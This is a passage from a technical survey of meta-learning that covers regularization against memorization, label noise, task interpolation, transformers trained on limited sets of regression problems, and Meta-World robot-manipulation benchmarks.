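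The term √(1/(2(n−1))) is about 0.10 for 50 environments and 0.01 for 5,000. The term for query examples is 0.19 when K = 15, and adding environments does not reduce it. The bound multiplies the sum of these terms by a square root greater than 3. With δ = 0.05 and, as the best case, shared weights that hold no information (KL = 0), the bound adds 0.90 to the training error for 50 environments and 0.75 for 5,000. With a KL of 100, it adds 3.0 for 50 environments, although the error cannot exceed 1.

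The bound is therefore too loose to guarantee anything useful about the pose experiment, but it motivates the form of the penalty. When KL is small, the square root is approximately a constant plus a multiple of KL, which gives Yin and colleagues' training objective. The corresponding β is about 0.047 for 50 environments and 0.026 for 5,000, so the bound implies a weaker penalty when there are more environments. In their experiments, Yin and colleagues chose β by trying powers of ten from 10⁻⁶ to 1.

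### Shuffled labels and label noise

Changing the environments can also prevent memorization. Ordinary data augmentation alters an input and keeps its label. Rajendran and colleagues' meta-augmentation instead keeps the input and alters the label, in the same way throughout an environment's support and query sets. The network can then predict the query labels only by inferring the alteration from the support set.

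Random label assignment in few-shot classification already works this way. Rajendran and colleagues measured its effect under three schemes, with one example for each of five classes. Fixed groups always contain the same five classes in the same order, reordered groups shuffle the labels within those groups, and fresh groups draw both the classes and their order at random. In the D'Claw benchmark, the system sees pictures of objects held by a robotic claw and has to decide whether an object is in the correct orientation, so each environment has two classes.

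| Accuracy in per cent | Fixed groups | Reordered groups | Fresh groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML, Omniglot | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| MAML, MiniImageNet | 30.2 | 42.7 | 46.0 |
| MAML, D'Claw | 72.5 | 79.8 | 83.1 |
| Prototypical network, MiniImageNet | 32.5 | 32.5 | 37.2 |

Most of MAML's gain on MiniImageNet comes from shuffling the labels, and mixing the classes adds about three points. The prototypical network ignores label order, so it gains only from mixing the classes. On Omniglot with five classes, MAML scored 98.1 per cent even with fixed labels when Rajendran and colleagues stopped training at the best validation score. They attribute this to the amount of training data.

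Shuffling works only when the order of the labels does not matter. It cannot be used for a single numerical output such as an angle, and in the prescription example it would match symptoms with the wrong drugs.

For numerical targets, Rajendran and colleagues add a random number ε to all the labels in an environment. If ε is 2, a picture with the label 3 gets the label 5. The same picture now has different correct answers in different environments, so storing one reference orientation per object no longer suffices. Under suitable conditions,

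H(Y′ | X) = H(Y | X) + H(ε),

where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the label given the input, H(ε) is the uncertainty about the noise, and Y′ is the altered label. With four equally likely values of ε, the network has to extract at least two bits from the support set.

Noise from a continuous range made MAML underfit the training data. MAML did best with only two noise values, and regularized MAML did best with four. The formula fails when the labels are already as uncertain as they can be, because altering them can't add any uncertainty. More generally, the method needs targets that remain meaningful after a shift.

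Yao, Huang and colleagues object that a constant shift forces the network to make some use of the support set but adds little knowledge to the shared part, because the network can undo the shift by changing one bias (a number it adds to its output). They argue that a useful augmentation should do both. Their alternative, MetaMix, blends support and query examples from the same environment and trains the outer loop on the blends. For instance, it might combine 70 per cent of one picture's features with 30 per cent of another's, and blend their labels in the same proportions.

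### Using the support set and still failing

A system can depend on its support set during training and still fail in new environments. Rajendran and colleagues call this learner overfitting, because the problem is in how the system learns from support data. Two of their MAML runs on fixed-label MiniImageNet differed only in the random seed. One scored well on training environments before adaptation, which is the sign of memorization. The other scored poorly before adaptation and well after it, so it was using the support set, but it also did badly on held-out classes.

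Measuring accuracy before adaptation cannot reveal this fault. The fault may explain why MAML started at chance in Yin and colleagues' MiniImageNet test with five examples and still ended 12 points behind the regularized version. Learner overfitting can also occur when the environments are mutually exclusive. In one form, the learner uses the support set only to recognize a training environment. Transformers trained on a limited set of regression problems can do this, acting as if no other environments exist.

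Label noise helps against both faults because it removes the fixed answers and adds new environments. *Rethinking Meta-Learning from a Learning Lens* links overfitting to the choice of training environments. In its small experiment, MAML could overfit or underfit depending on the environments, and did better with more complex ones.

The term's meaning varies between papers. *Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting* (Gogoi, Tiwari and Verma, 2024) uses "learner overfitting" for a model that fits one environment's support examples and then fails on its query examples. This is ordinary overfitting in the inner loop, and more support data would reduce it.

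### Repeating the pose experiment

Later results complicate the original comparison. Yao, Zhang and Finn (2021), in *Meta-Learning with Fewer Tasks through Task Interpolation*, reran the methods on the same split of 50 training and 15 test objects. Chelsea Finn also co-authored the original experiment. The table lists the mean squared errors on new objects.

| Method | Yin and colleagues | Rajendran and colleagues | Yao, Zhang and Finn |
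|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 5.39 | 3.74 | 2.38 |
| MAML with penalty on shared weights | 2.26 | 2.41 | 2.36 |
| MAML with label noise | | 2.34 | 2.30 |
| MAML with penalty and label noise | | 1.71 | |
| MAML with MetaMix | | | 2.06 |
| MAML with interpolation between objects | | | 1.98 |
| Neural process | 8.48 | | |
| Neural process with penalty | 2.89 | | |
| Neural process with label noise | | 2.51 | |

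Plain MAML's error falls from 5.39 to 2.38 across the three experiments, while the regularized version's stays near 2.3. In the latest experiment, the penalty lowers the error by 0.02, much less than the uncertainty of about 0.09 on each score. Yao, Zhang and Finn do not explain why plain MAML improved. Fewer of its runs may have ended in the memorizing solution. In the first experiment, plain MAML's error had a standard deviation of 1.31 over five runs, against 0.09 for the regularized version, as one would expect if only some runs memorized.

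The pose results for MAML are thus weak evidence that memorization is a serious problem for gradient-based systems in general. The neural process provides stronger evidence, because its error matched that of a constant guess and label noise alone reduced it to 2.51. Fixed-label Omniglot also provides stronger evidence, because the network clearly stored the labels.

### Interpolating between environments

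Yao, Zhang and Finn's method creates new environments from pairs of existing ones. It picks a layer of the network at random and blends the activations h and labels y from environments i and j:

h = λhᵢ + (1 − λ)hⱼ, y = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

The method blends both the support sets and the query sets, using a random weight λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.75, a chair with the label 4 and a sofa with the label 8 give a mixture with the label 5. Fifty objects form 1,225 pairs, each with a continuous range of mixtures. For classification with different classes in each environment, the method blends one class from each environment and treats the result as a new class.

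Blending examples of the same object gave most of the improvement on pose, lowering the error from 2.38 to 2.07. Blending different objects lowered it to 2.02, and using both lowered it to 1.98. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Blending across environments mattered more for coloured, rotated and resized digits, where accuracy rose from 57.3 per cent to 62.6 with blending within environments and to 65.3 with blending between them.

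The equation for y works only when the labels mean the same thing in both environments. It also does not suit prototypical networks, which need distinct classes to average, so Yao, Zhang and Finn always use the version that creates new classes with those networks. *Set-based Meta-Interpolation for Few-Task Meta-Learning* (2022) replaces the fixed formula with a network that learns to blend two environments, trained so that a system trained on the mixtures does well on separate validation environments. This improved prototypical networks on images, text, molecules and sound, but it sets aside some environments for validation when they are already scarce.

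### Changing the path of training

Some later methods leave the data unchanged and try to steer training away from the memorizing solution. Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, observe that the inner loop of a memorizing MAML network hardly changes its weights, so the network ends up with nearly the same weights in every environment. Their outer loop therefore rewards adapted weights that lie far apart, relative to how much the environments differ.

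On fixed-label Omniglot with 20 classes and one example, this raised accuracy from 22.5 to 58.4 per cent in the best of six settings. The other five scored between 24 and 42 per cent, and the standard deviations ranged from 14 to 25 points. Large distances between adapted weights show that the support set changes the network, but not that the change is useful.

Gogoi and colleagues add random noise to the gradient steps of the inner loop, the outer loop or both, so that training may settle on a different solution. They report that this cut error from 0.15 to 0.02 on a sine-wave problem that allows memorization. On fixed-label MiniImageNet with one example per class, they report about 32 per cent accuracy, compared with 26.3 for MAML and 43.6 for Yin and colleagues' regularizer.

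These results need independent confirmation. The noise on Omniglot had a standard deviation of about 10⁻⁷, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the spread of the starting weights, and it is unclear how such small changes could prevent memorization. The paper reports the same accuracy, 82.36 per cent, for all three placements of the noise on both Omniglot and D'Claw, although its text gives 73.1 for D'Claw. The paper's other proposal retrains the shared part with gradients from a test environment, so that environment is no longer held out.

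None of these methods replaces real variety among the training environments. When Yao, Zhang and Finn cut MiniImageNet from 64 training classes to 12, MAML scored 52.1 per cent with five examples per class, and interpolation raised this to 55.2 per cent. Small MAML networks trained on all 64 classes score about 62 per cent.

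## Transformers trained on a limited set of regression problems

During training, it is hard to tell whether a system has learned to learn or only uses its support set to recognize a training environment. Linear regression lets researchers distinguish the two, because they can calculate exactly what each kind of system would predict and compare a trained network's predictions with both.

These experiments use a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Its input is a sequence of examples from one regression problem (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on), and it predicts each target y from everything before it. Each target therefore serves first as a query and then as a support example. The attention operation compares the latest input with earlier ones and combines information from them. The inner loop is in-context learning, during which the weights stay fixed. The environment-specific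 part consists of activations that are discarded when the sequence ends. The outer loop is pretraining, which adjusts the weights over many sequences.

### Two priors and their predictions

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, drew M vectors of eight numbers from a standard normal distribution. Each vector w is one environment. For every training sequence, they picked one of the M vectors at random, drew 16 new inputs and set each target to y = w·x plus noise with variance 0.25. The standard run used 128 million sequences, all different but all generated from the same M vectors. To test transfer, they drew new vectors from the same distribution.

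The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is x·ŵ, where ŵ is the average of all possible vectors, weighted by how plausible each one is given the examples. By Bayes' rule,

plausibility of w ∝ p(w) · exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the noise variance and p(w) is the prior, the plausibility of w before any examples. The exponential depends only on the examples in the sequence, so the outer loop has to supply the prior. On this reading, the question of what the shared part has learned becomes a question about which prior it holds.

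One candidate is a prior that allows only the M training vectors. The estimate ŵ is then a weighted average of those vectors, and the best-fitting ones get most of the weight. This is the memorizing predictor. The other candidate is the bell curve from which the vectors came. With that prior, the average works out to ridge regression,

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs in its rows and y the targets. Ridge regression is ordinary least squares with a slight pull towards zero, and it contains no information about the training vectors.

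The memorizing predictor and ridge regression are easy to compare in one dimension. Let the training vectors be +1 and −1, and let a new environment have the true value 0.2. The four examples all have x = 1 and y = 0.2. The squared errors add up to 2.56 for +1 and 5.76 for −1. Dividing by 2σ² = 0.5 gives exponents of −5.12 and −11.52, so +1 is about 600 times as plausible as −1. The memorizing predictor therefore estimates 0.997, while ridge regression estimates 0.8/4.25 = 0.188.

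| True value | Observations | Memorizing predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.997 | 0.188 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 1.000 | 0.197 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.000 | 0.941 |

More observations make the memorizing predictor more confident in its wrong answer when the true vector is not one of the training vectors. If it is one of them, the memorizing predictor is nearly exact after a single observation, while ridge regression needs many. The outer loop scores the network only on training vectors, so the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss. A network that does well on new vectors has therefore not fully minimized its training loss. Raventós and colleagues call such a network non-Bayesian for this reason, although ridge regression is Bayesian under the wider prior.

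### Where the network switches

With up to about 64 training vectors, the network's error on those vectors closely matched the memorizing predictor's, and it did much worse than ridge regression on new vectors. Above 64, it began to beat the memorizing predictor on new vectors, but its training loss was higher. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) training vectors, it matched ridge regression, even on vectors halfway between two training vectors, while the memorizing predictor still did clearly worse.

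A network might do this by storing slightly blurred copies of the training vectors. To test that idea, Raventós and colleagues replaced each point in the memorizing predictor's prior with a small bell curve, choosing the width that worked best on new vectors. At moderate diversity, the network still did better than this modified predictor. In another run, they drew the vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. Above the threshold, the network matched the best predictor for that distribution. The outer loop had thus learned the shape of the environment distribution from a finite sample, and not just a general tendency to pull estimates towards zero.

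Performance changes smoothly between the two predictors as M grows. Raventós and colleagues found a sharper boundary by holding M fixed and adding more sequences per vector. With fewer than 2¹⁴ vectors, the extra data moved the network's predictions towards the memorizing predictor. With 2¹⁵ or more, it moved them towards ridge regression. The task-diversity threshold is the value of M at which this effect reverses. It was the same whether they doubled the number of sequences per training step or the number of steps. For a smaller network, with four layers instead of eight, the threshold was about 2¹¹·⁵, or 2,900 vectors.

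Extra data can have opposite effects because a network can lower its training loss either by computing ridge regression more accurately or by exploiting the particular training vectors. Below the threshold, more training lets it exploit those vectors more fully. Above it, a predictor that memorizes the vectors has only slightly lower training loss than ridge regression and must store many of them, so the network stays near ridge regression and further training mostly refines the approximation.

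Raventós and colleagues found some evidence that training follows a different path above the threshold. Small networks trained on up to about a thousand vectors came closest to ridge regression partway through training and then moved away. The step at which they were closest grew roughly as M^0.47, so it nearly doubled when the number of vectors quadrupled. Above the threshold, the distance to ridge regression kept falling even in a run four times as long. Raventós and colleagues also averaged the weights of a network trained on a finite set of vectors with those of a network trained on unlimited vectors. With about 2¹³ vectors or more, averaging hardly raised the training loss, which suggests that the two networks had found similar solutions.

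In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion that more training only brings such a network closer to the generalizing predictor. With 256 or 512 environments, their networks got closer to both predictors over 100,000 steps, but they approached the memorizing one faster. They suspect that with enough training the networks would move away from the generalizing predictor.

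### What moves the threshold

Raventós and colleagues varied the dimension while keeping the signal-to-noise ratio constant and giving the network twice as many examples as dimensions. The threshold rose from about 2¹⁴ vectors in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32, or about 2,000 vectors per dimension each time. The memorizing predictor needs stored vectors near every possible new one, and the number required grows exponentially with dimension, faster than the threshold did. With 2²⁰ vectors, the network's distance from ridge regression hardly depended on dimension, while the memorizing predictor's distance increased with dimension.

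Weight decay lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. Making the small network wider or deeper raised the threshold, but widening the base network made no difference. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that networks with wider internal layers memorized more. A larger network may therefore need more diverse environments before it generalizes, at least up to some size.

Generalization depends on how widely the training vectors are spread, as well as on how many there are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained transformers on vectors from a cap of a sphere, the region within some angle of one pole, and tested them on vectors near the opposite pole. The networks generalized only when that angle exceeded about 120 degrees, whatever the dimension. In three dimensions, such a cap covers three quarters of the sphere. Raventós and colleagues'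 test is easier in this respect because its new vectors come from the same distribution as the training vectors and lie in directions the training set covers well.

### A solvable version

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, explain part of this behaviour with mathematics. They simplify attention until the network's prediction is essentially

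ŷ = x·Γs, with s = (d/ℓ) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ,

where d is the dimension, ℓ the number of examples and Γ a matrix that the outer loop learns. The inputs have variance 1/d in each direction, so s is a noisy estimate of w. The inner loop computes s, and Γ converts it into a good estimate. An additional column in Γ lets the prediction depend on the average squared target, which does not affect the main argument.

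Γ has about d² entries, so pretraining needs on the order of d² sequences. The number of training vectors matters separately. Lu and colleagues measure task generalization by subtracting the error on training vectors from the error on new ones. Ridge regression scores zero on this measure. In the limit of large dimensions, long contexts and plentiful data, the gap for k training vectors is

(1 − k/d) · (1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) when k < d, and 0 when k > d.

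Here ρ is the noise variance and c is the limiting ratio of n/d² to ℓ/d, where n is the number of training sequences. With no noise, 50 vectors in 100 dimensions leave a gap of 0.5, half the variance of the targets. The vectors span only half of the directions, so the coverage condition from linear representation learning fails here too. With finite data and context, the gap shrinks in proportion to d/k but doesn't reach zero.

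In both the theory and the transformer experiments, the number of vectors needed grows in proportion to dimension. But the theory puts the transition at one vector per dimension, while Raventós and colleagues found about 2,000 per dimension. The two numbers probably have different causes. Turnbull and Simon (2026) point out in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that linear attention cannot express the memorizing predictor, because that predictor depends exponentially on the examples. A linear model can therefore generalize as soon as its training vectors cover the space, whereas a full transformer can still memorize the same vectors.

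### Why generalizing can come first

A network can approach ridge regression and only later move away from it, which is odd because the memorizing predictor has the lower training loss. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) documented this in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, using almost the same setting, with a two-layer transformer and a noise variance of 0.125. With 16 to 128 training vectors, the loss on new vectors fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the memorizing predictor. With 362 or more, it stayed low until training ended. The figure of 362 is far below Raventós and colleagues' threshold, partly because it describes the network at the end of training, while theirs marks the point where the effect of extra data reverses.

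Carroll and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off between loss and complexity. In Bayesian statistics, the score of a solution after n observations is approximately

n · loss + λ · ln n,

where a lower score is better and λ measures complexity, roughly as an effective number of parameters. Suppose the memorizing solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a λ higher by 20. The simpler solution then scores better until n reaches about 20,000. If the difference in loss is only 0.001, as it might be with many more training vectors, the switch comes at about 250,000. More vectors also raise the complexity of memorizing, which delays it further.

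Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so the formula is only a qualitative guide. Carroll and colleagues' estimates of λ partly support the formula. The complexity of the memorizing networks rose with M and exceeded that of ridge regression around the point where temporary generalization began. Unexpectedly, it levelled off above 32 vectors.

Wurgaft and colleagues turned a similar trade-off into quantitative predictions. They model a network's output as a mixture of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, with odds that change during training:

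log odds of memorizing = γN^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK^β.

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss, and ΔK^β is the penalty for its extra complexity. They estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, and they fit α, β and γ to a few training runs. In linear regression, the mixture accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the networks' predictions, on average. It also worked for classification and for guessing the contents of an urn from a sample of coloured balls. This is strong evidence that the two predictors describe the behaviour well, though the fitted formula does not show how the weights produce it.

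Turnbull and Simon derive the order of learning without fitting any parameters. They use kernel regression, which compares a new sequence with the training sequences through a fixed measure of similarity and so learns no features. Such a learner acquires simple polynomials of its input before complicated ones. It starts by predicting from the average training vector. The next useful terms have degree three, because they multiply yⱼ, xⱼ and the new input. When the training vectors average zero and spread equally in all directions, these terms give

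ŵ ≈ d/(L + d + 1) · Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ,

where L is the number of examples. This approximates ridge regression when L is large. Terms of degree five and above depend on finer statistics of the training vectors, such as skewness, and most of them serve to memorize. On this account a network generalizes while it underfits the memorizing solution, and generalization fades when the underfitting ends.

The vectors +1 and −1 have mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard normal distribution. They differ from it in their fourth-order statistics, which a learner has to acquire before it can memorize the pair. A learner that has acquired only the terms up to degree three would estimate about 0.13 in the example above, which is close to ridge regression's 0.188 and far from 0.997.

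Turnbull and Simon tested this prediction in three dimensions with four training vectors, chosen so that their average was zero and their spread was equal in every direction. A network with fixed random features learned to predict new vectors almost perfectly from 96 examples, and had not begun to memorize after a billion training sequences. They then trained 12-layer transformers on 256 vectors in eight dimensions. With ordinary random vectors, the transformers generalized only temporarily. Reducing the vectors' fourth-order statistics to 30 per cent of their usual size delayed memorization, and when these statistics were removed, the network generalized until training ended.

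How closely the distribution of training vectors resembles a bell curve therefore matters more here than the number of vectors. A larger random sample helps largely because its statistics are closer to those of the full distribution. The experiment with fixed features also shows that the shared part doesn't need learned features to generalize to new regression vectors, although Turnbull and Simon expect that learning them makes training more efficient.

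### Whether generalization lasts

The Bayesian trade-off implies that networks always reach the memorizing solution eventually, but Carroll and colleagues found that theirs kept using ridge regression when M was large. They list limited capacity and too little training among the possible reasons and leave the question open.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for a capacity limit in a related problem. Their environments are Markov chains, random processes that move between ten states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A network can generalize by counting which states followed the current one earlier in the sequence, or memorize by working out which of the K training chains produced the sequence and recalling that chain's probabilities. The paper locates the circuit for each method inside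 a two-layer transformer. The memorizing circuit condenses the sequence into a single vector that identifies the chain. When the researchers replaced this vector with one from another chain, the network predicted according to the other chain.

With fewer than about 94 chains, the network never learned to generalize by counting transitions. Memorization started sooner, and whichever circuit predicts better early on receives most of the further training. Slowing the generalizing circuit's learning roughly doubled this boundary, and telling the network which chain it was reading raised it tenfold, so the outcome depends on how quickly each circuit learns relative to the other. Above about 94 chains, the network generalized temporarily. This period lengthened steeply with the number of chains and, by extrapolation, becomes infinite at about 7,000. Gibson and colleagues suggest that the memorizing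 circuit cannot store more chains than that. A capacity limit would also explain why Raventós and colleagues' smaller network had a lower threshold.

The amount of data matters as well. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculated how much a learner needs in order to memorize. In their model, each document contains words from one of D topics, and a topic is a list of probabilities for K words. To generalize, a network predicts a word's probability as (its count so far + 1)/(t + K) after t words. The data required to learn this rule do not depend on D. Memorizing requires all D(K − 1) probabilities, and with N documents of T words the best possible learner still has an excess loss of about

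D(K − 1)/(2NT).

With 512 topics, 32 words and documents of 128 words, 1,240 documents reduce this to 0.05. Ten times as many topics would need ten times as many documents. One-layer transformers followed the same curve, which had no fitted parameters, and they generalized early and memorized later. Diversity therefore lengthens the period in which a network generalizes, but a network with enough capacity and data will still eventually memorize.

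The measurements differ on how fast the period widens. In Raventós and colleagues' results, the time of closest approach to ridge regression grows more slowly than M, with an exponent of 0.47. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time to memorization grows faster than the number of environments. However, they studied the urn problem and measured when the network is equally far from both predictors, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds the same broad pattern in a simplified model, where the loss on new problems rises during training when diversity is low and falls steadily when it is high.

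Generalization doesn't always come first. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) reports that a network classifying Omniglot characters relied on its context early and on its weights later, but one fitting sine waves did the reverse. A network can also combine the two strategies. In a classification problem, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes in-context learning giving way to a strategy that uses both the labels in the context and associations stored in the weights. Both strategies were active for a long stretch of training.

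### How far this carries to language models

In these experiments, the experimenters define what an environment is and can count how many they use. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide a body of text into tasks or measure its diversity, so a threshold of 2¹⁴ vectors can't be converted into a number of documents or instructions. The researchers suggest that since a moderate number of vectors was enough in regression, language models may learn tasks in context that are very different from their training text. This is a conjecture, and their own test vectors came from the training distribution.

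The networks can also fail when the inputs change but the vectors do not. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, cited by Lu and colleagues, found that transformers with linear attention perform poorly when the inputs in a sequence follow a different distribution from those in training. This happens because Γ contains a correction for the spread of the training inputs. A language model's prompts vary in many such ways at once.

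The effect of data quantity seems more likely to carry over. Below the threshold, more sequences from the same vectors made the network worse at new vectors, so a larger dataset with the same variety could weaken in-context learning. This is hard to check because text collections usually gain variety as they grow. Turnbull and Simon also note that relying on context is not always desirable. If a prompt contains false statements, a language model may do better using what it learned in training.

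## Robot manipulation with ten or forty-five training tasks

In the regression experiments, every new vector came from the same distribution as the training vectors. A robot arm trained to push blocks faces a bigger change when it has to open a drawer. Meta-World, a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks, measures how well meta-learning handles such changes.

Meta-World has fifty tasks for one simulated arm, such as opening a door, pressing a button and inserting a peg into a hole. The tasks share one input and output format, so the same network can attempt any of them. At each step the network receives 39 numbers: the position of the hand, the opening of the gripper, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same quantities from the previous step, and the goal position. It outputs four numbers, three that move the hand and one that moves the gripper. Researchers report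 the success rate, the percentage of attempts that achieve the task's goal.

In the meta-learning tests, the benchmark replaces the goal position with zeros, so the agent has to discover the goal from its rewards. Environments with different goals are therefore mutually exclusive.

### Changes of parameter and changes of kind

The simplest test, ML1, uses a single task, and the training and held-out environments differ only in the position of the goal or object. This variation is parametric because a few numbers fully describe it. In ML10, the agent trains on ten tasks and is tested on five others. In ML45, it trains on 45 and is tested on the remaining five. A new task is a non-parametric variation. Changing a few numbers cannot turn pushing a block into opening a door, so an agent cannot reach the new task by interpolating between old ones.

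Each Meta-World task is a family of environments. With fifty goal positions per task, ML10 has about 500 training environments but only ten kinds of behaviour.

An agent can do well in ML1 if its shared part holds one skill and a way of searching for the goal. Only ML10 and ML45 test whether the shared part helps with a skill the agent has never practised. Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions* also lists multi-task tests such as MT10 and MT50, in which the agent receives a label for the current task and is scored on its training tasks. Those scores measure how many skills one network can hold, not whether the skills transfer.

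### Scores under two sets of rewards

When Meta-World's creators first tested existing methods on it, the methods generally failed to learn diverse sets of tasks and did even worse on entirely new ones. Later papers reported better numbers, but McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that many of these comparisons were invalid because the benchmark's maintainers had replaced its reward functions without documenting the change.

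In the original version, V1, the reward for picking up an object and placing it ranges from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step. In the later version, V2, it ranges from 0 to 10, and the other tasks use a similar scale. The next table shows how this change affected the success rates, in per cent, of two multi-task methods on MT10.

| Method | Published score | Re-run with V1 | Re-run with V2 |
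|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 (V1) | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| MOORE | 88.7 (V2) | 61.4 | 83.2 |

MOORE's published 17-point lead came from the easier rewards. When both methods use the same rewards, Soft Modularization scores slightly higher than MOORE with the V2 rewards and ten points higher with the V1 rewards.

McLean and colleagues then re-ran MAML and RL², the recurrent network that adapts through its hidden state, ten times each on ML10 and ML45. On held-out tasks, MAML with either set of rewards and RL² with V2 had modest scores that were statistically indistinguishable. RL² with V1 did much worse, matching its score in the original evaluation. RL² reads the raw reward as an input, so rewards in the hundreds probably disrupted its training. Part of its original failure on new tasks therefore came from the scale of the rewards rather than from poor transfer.

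Adding training tasks did not help MAML either. McLean and colleagues built an intermediate set, ML25, and found that MAML performed about the same with 10, 25 and 45 training tasks. In earlier sections, more environments usually helped once they covered new directions. They may not have helped here because the inner loop is too weak to use the extra variety, or because the outer loop learned too little of each task for the variety to matter.

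### What MAML learns from ten tasks

Results from a single system support the second explanation. Atamuradov (2025), in *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, trained a small network with MAML for 300 outer steps, taking one inner gradient step per environment. The final success rate was 21.0 per cent on training tasks and 13.2 per cent on held-out tasks.

Throughout training, the policy loss was above zero before the inner step and below zero after it. But this loss is only used to compute gradients, and its level does not measure how well the arm performs. The total reward on held-out tasks is better evidence. In the tasks of opening a drawer and placing an object on a shelf, the first step raised the reward substantially, but later steps added little or reduced it. In the door-closing task, the reward rose more slowly but kept rising. In the lever-pulling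 task, the adapted network did barely better than an untrained one.

Higher reward did not always mean success. Despite the gains from the first step, the arm never placed the object on the shelf and opened the drawer in only 4 per cent of attempts. Meta-World also rewards partial progress, such as moving the hand towards the object, so adaptation can increase the reward without the arm completing the task.

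The averages conceal large differences between tasks.

| Training task | Success (%) | Held-out task | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | 80 | Close door | 42 |
| Close drawer | 55 | Sweep into | 20 |
| Press button from above | 30 | Open drawer | 4 |
| Sweep | 25 | Place on shelf | 0 |
| Insert peg | 5 | Pull lever | 0 |
| Basketball | 5 | | |
| Reach | 3 | | |
| Open window | 0 | | |

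Atamuradov attributes the successes on the door and sweeping tasks to similar tasks in training. But training also included closing the drawer, which hardly helped the arm open it. The type of contact may matter more than the object. McLean and colleagues group closing doors and drawers with the tasks that require only applying force, while opening a drawer also requires a grasp. A network that has learned to push things can therefore close a door it has only practiced opening, but it can't open a drawer by pushing.

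The table omits push and pick-place, two of ML10's ten training tasks, because the study's text does not list them. The network probably trained on all ten, though. The five held-out scores average exactly 13.2 per cent, as reported, but the eight listed training scores average 25.4 per cent, not the reported 21.0. If the reported average covers ten tasks, the two missing ones must average about 3.3 per cent, the same as reach.

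Early in training, the success rate was higher on the held-out tasks than on the training tasks. The training tasks then improved steadily, while the held-out score levelled off and slipped a little. Atamuradov takes this as a sign that the starting point was general at first and then specialized. The pattern resembles that of the transformers that approached ridge regression and later moved towards the memorizing predictor, but the evidence here is much weaker. The two curves average different tasks, and some of the held-out ones may be easier for a barely trained arm, such as closing a door, which can succeed with a clumsy push. Atamuradov suggests stopping training early to keep the more general starting point, but choosing when to stop would require validation tasks separate from the five test tasks.

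The network's success rate in training was 21 per cent, so it had not learned most of its training tasks. In pose prediction, by contrast, the memorizing networks fitted their training objects almost perfectly. The manipulation network trained on about 9 million simulation steps before adaptation, and perhaps as many again after it, spread over all the tasks. When Meta-World's designers tested the V2 rewards, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm reached a success rate of about 90 per cent on at least 45 of the fifty tasks, using up to 20 million steps on each. The eight-point gap between training and held-out tasks is small beside the 79 points by which training fell short of full success.

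### Fine-tuning as a rival

Pooled training followed by a new head matched or beat most meta-learning methods on MiniImageNet. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is to train one policy on all the training tasks together, then continue ordinary training on the new task. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Mandi, Abbeel and James, 2022) compared this with Reptile, PEARL and RL², which all have an outer loop. Reptile, a simpler relative of first-order MAML, takes several gradient steps on one environment, then moves the starting point part of the way towards the result. PEARL encodes recent experience into a short description of the task, which the policy receives as an extra input.

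The experiments used three benchmarks of increasing difficulty. On Coinrun, a video game with generated levels, the agents trained on up to 10,000 levels and then faced 20 new ones. The fine-tuned agents learned fastest and reached the highest scores. The Reptile agents improved with practice but ended with lower scores, and the RL² agents did not improve. More training levels helped the fine-tuned policy, but the levels differ only in colours and layout, which resembles parametric variation.

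RLBench, a set of robot tasks that the agent sees through cameras, is closer to ML10. Mandi and colleagues trained on ten of eleven tasks and tested on the eleventh, and repeated this for five different held-out tasks. Without any demonstrations of the new task, fine-tuning did as well as Reptile and much better than PEARL or learning from scratch. On Atari video games, with up to ten training games and five new ones, no method consistently beat learning from scratch. Mandi and colleagues suspect that the images and controls vary too much from game to game.

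PEARL's failure looks like the kind of memorization seen in the pose experiment. On new RLBench tasks, it started at the same level as the other pretrained agents but did not improve. Mandi and colleagues explain that the training tasks look so different that the agent can identify its task from a single image, so it never has to learn to infer the task from experience. In PEARL's original tests, the environments looked alike, and the agent could tell them apart only from experience.

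Fine-tuning and Reptile change all the weights on the new task, while PEARL and RL² keep theirs fixed, so the comparison tests the inner loop as well as the shared part. The inner loop is also long, with fine-tuning on Coinrun taking 2 million steps per level, more than a thousand times the 1,500 steps in the ten episodes of Atamuradov's experiment. The results show that an outer loop adds little when the learner can practise the new task at length. They are weaker evidence about adaptation in a few attempts, though Mandi and colleagues cite an earlier result in which fine-tuning also beat MAML and RL² on ML10 and ML45.

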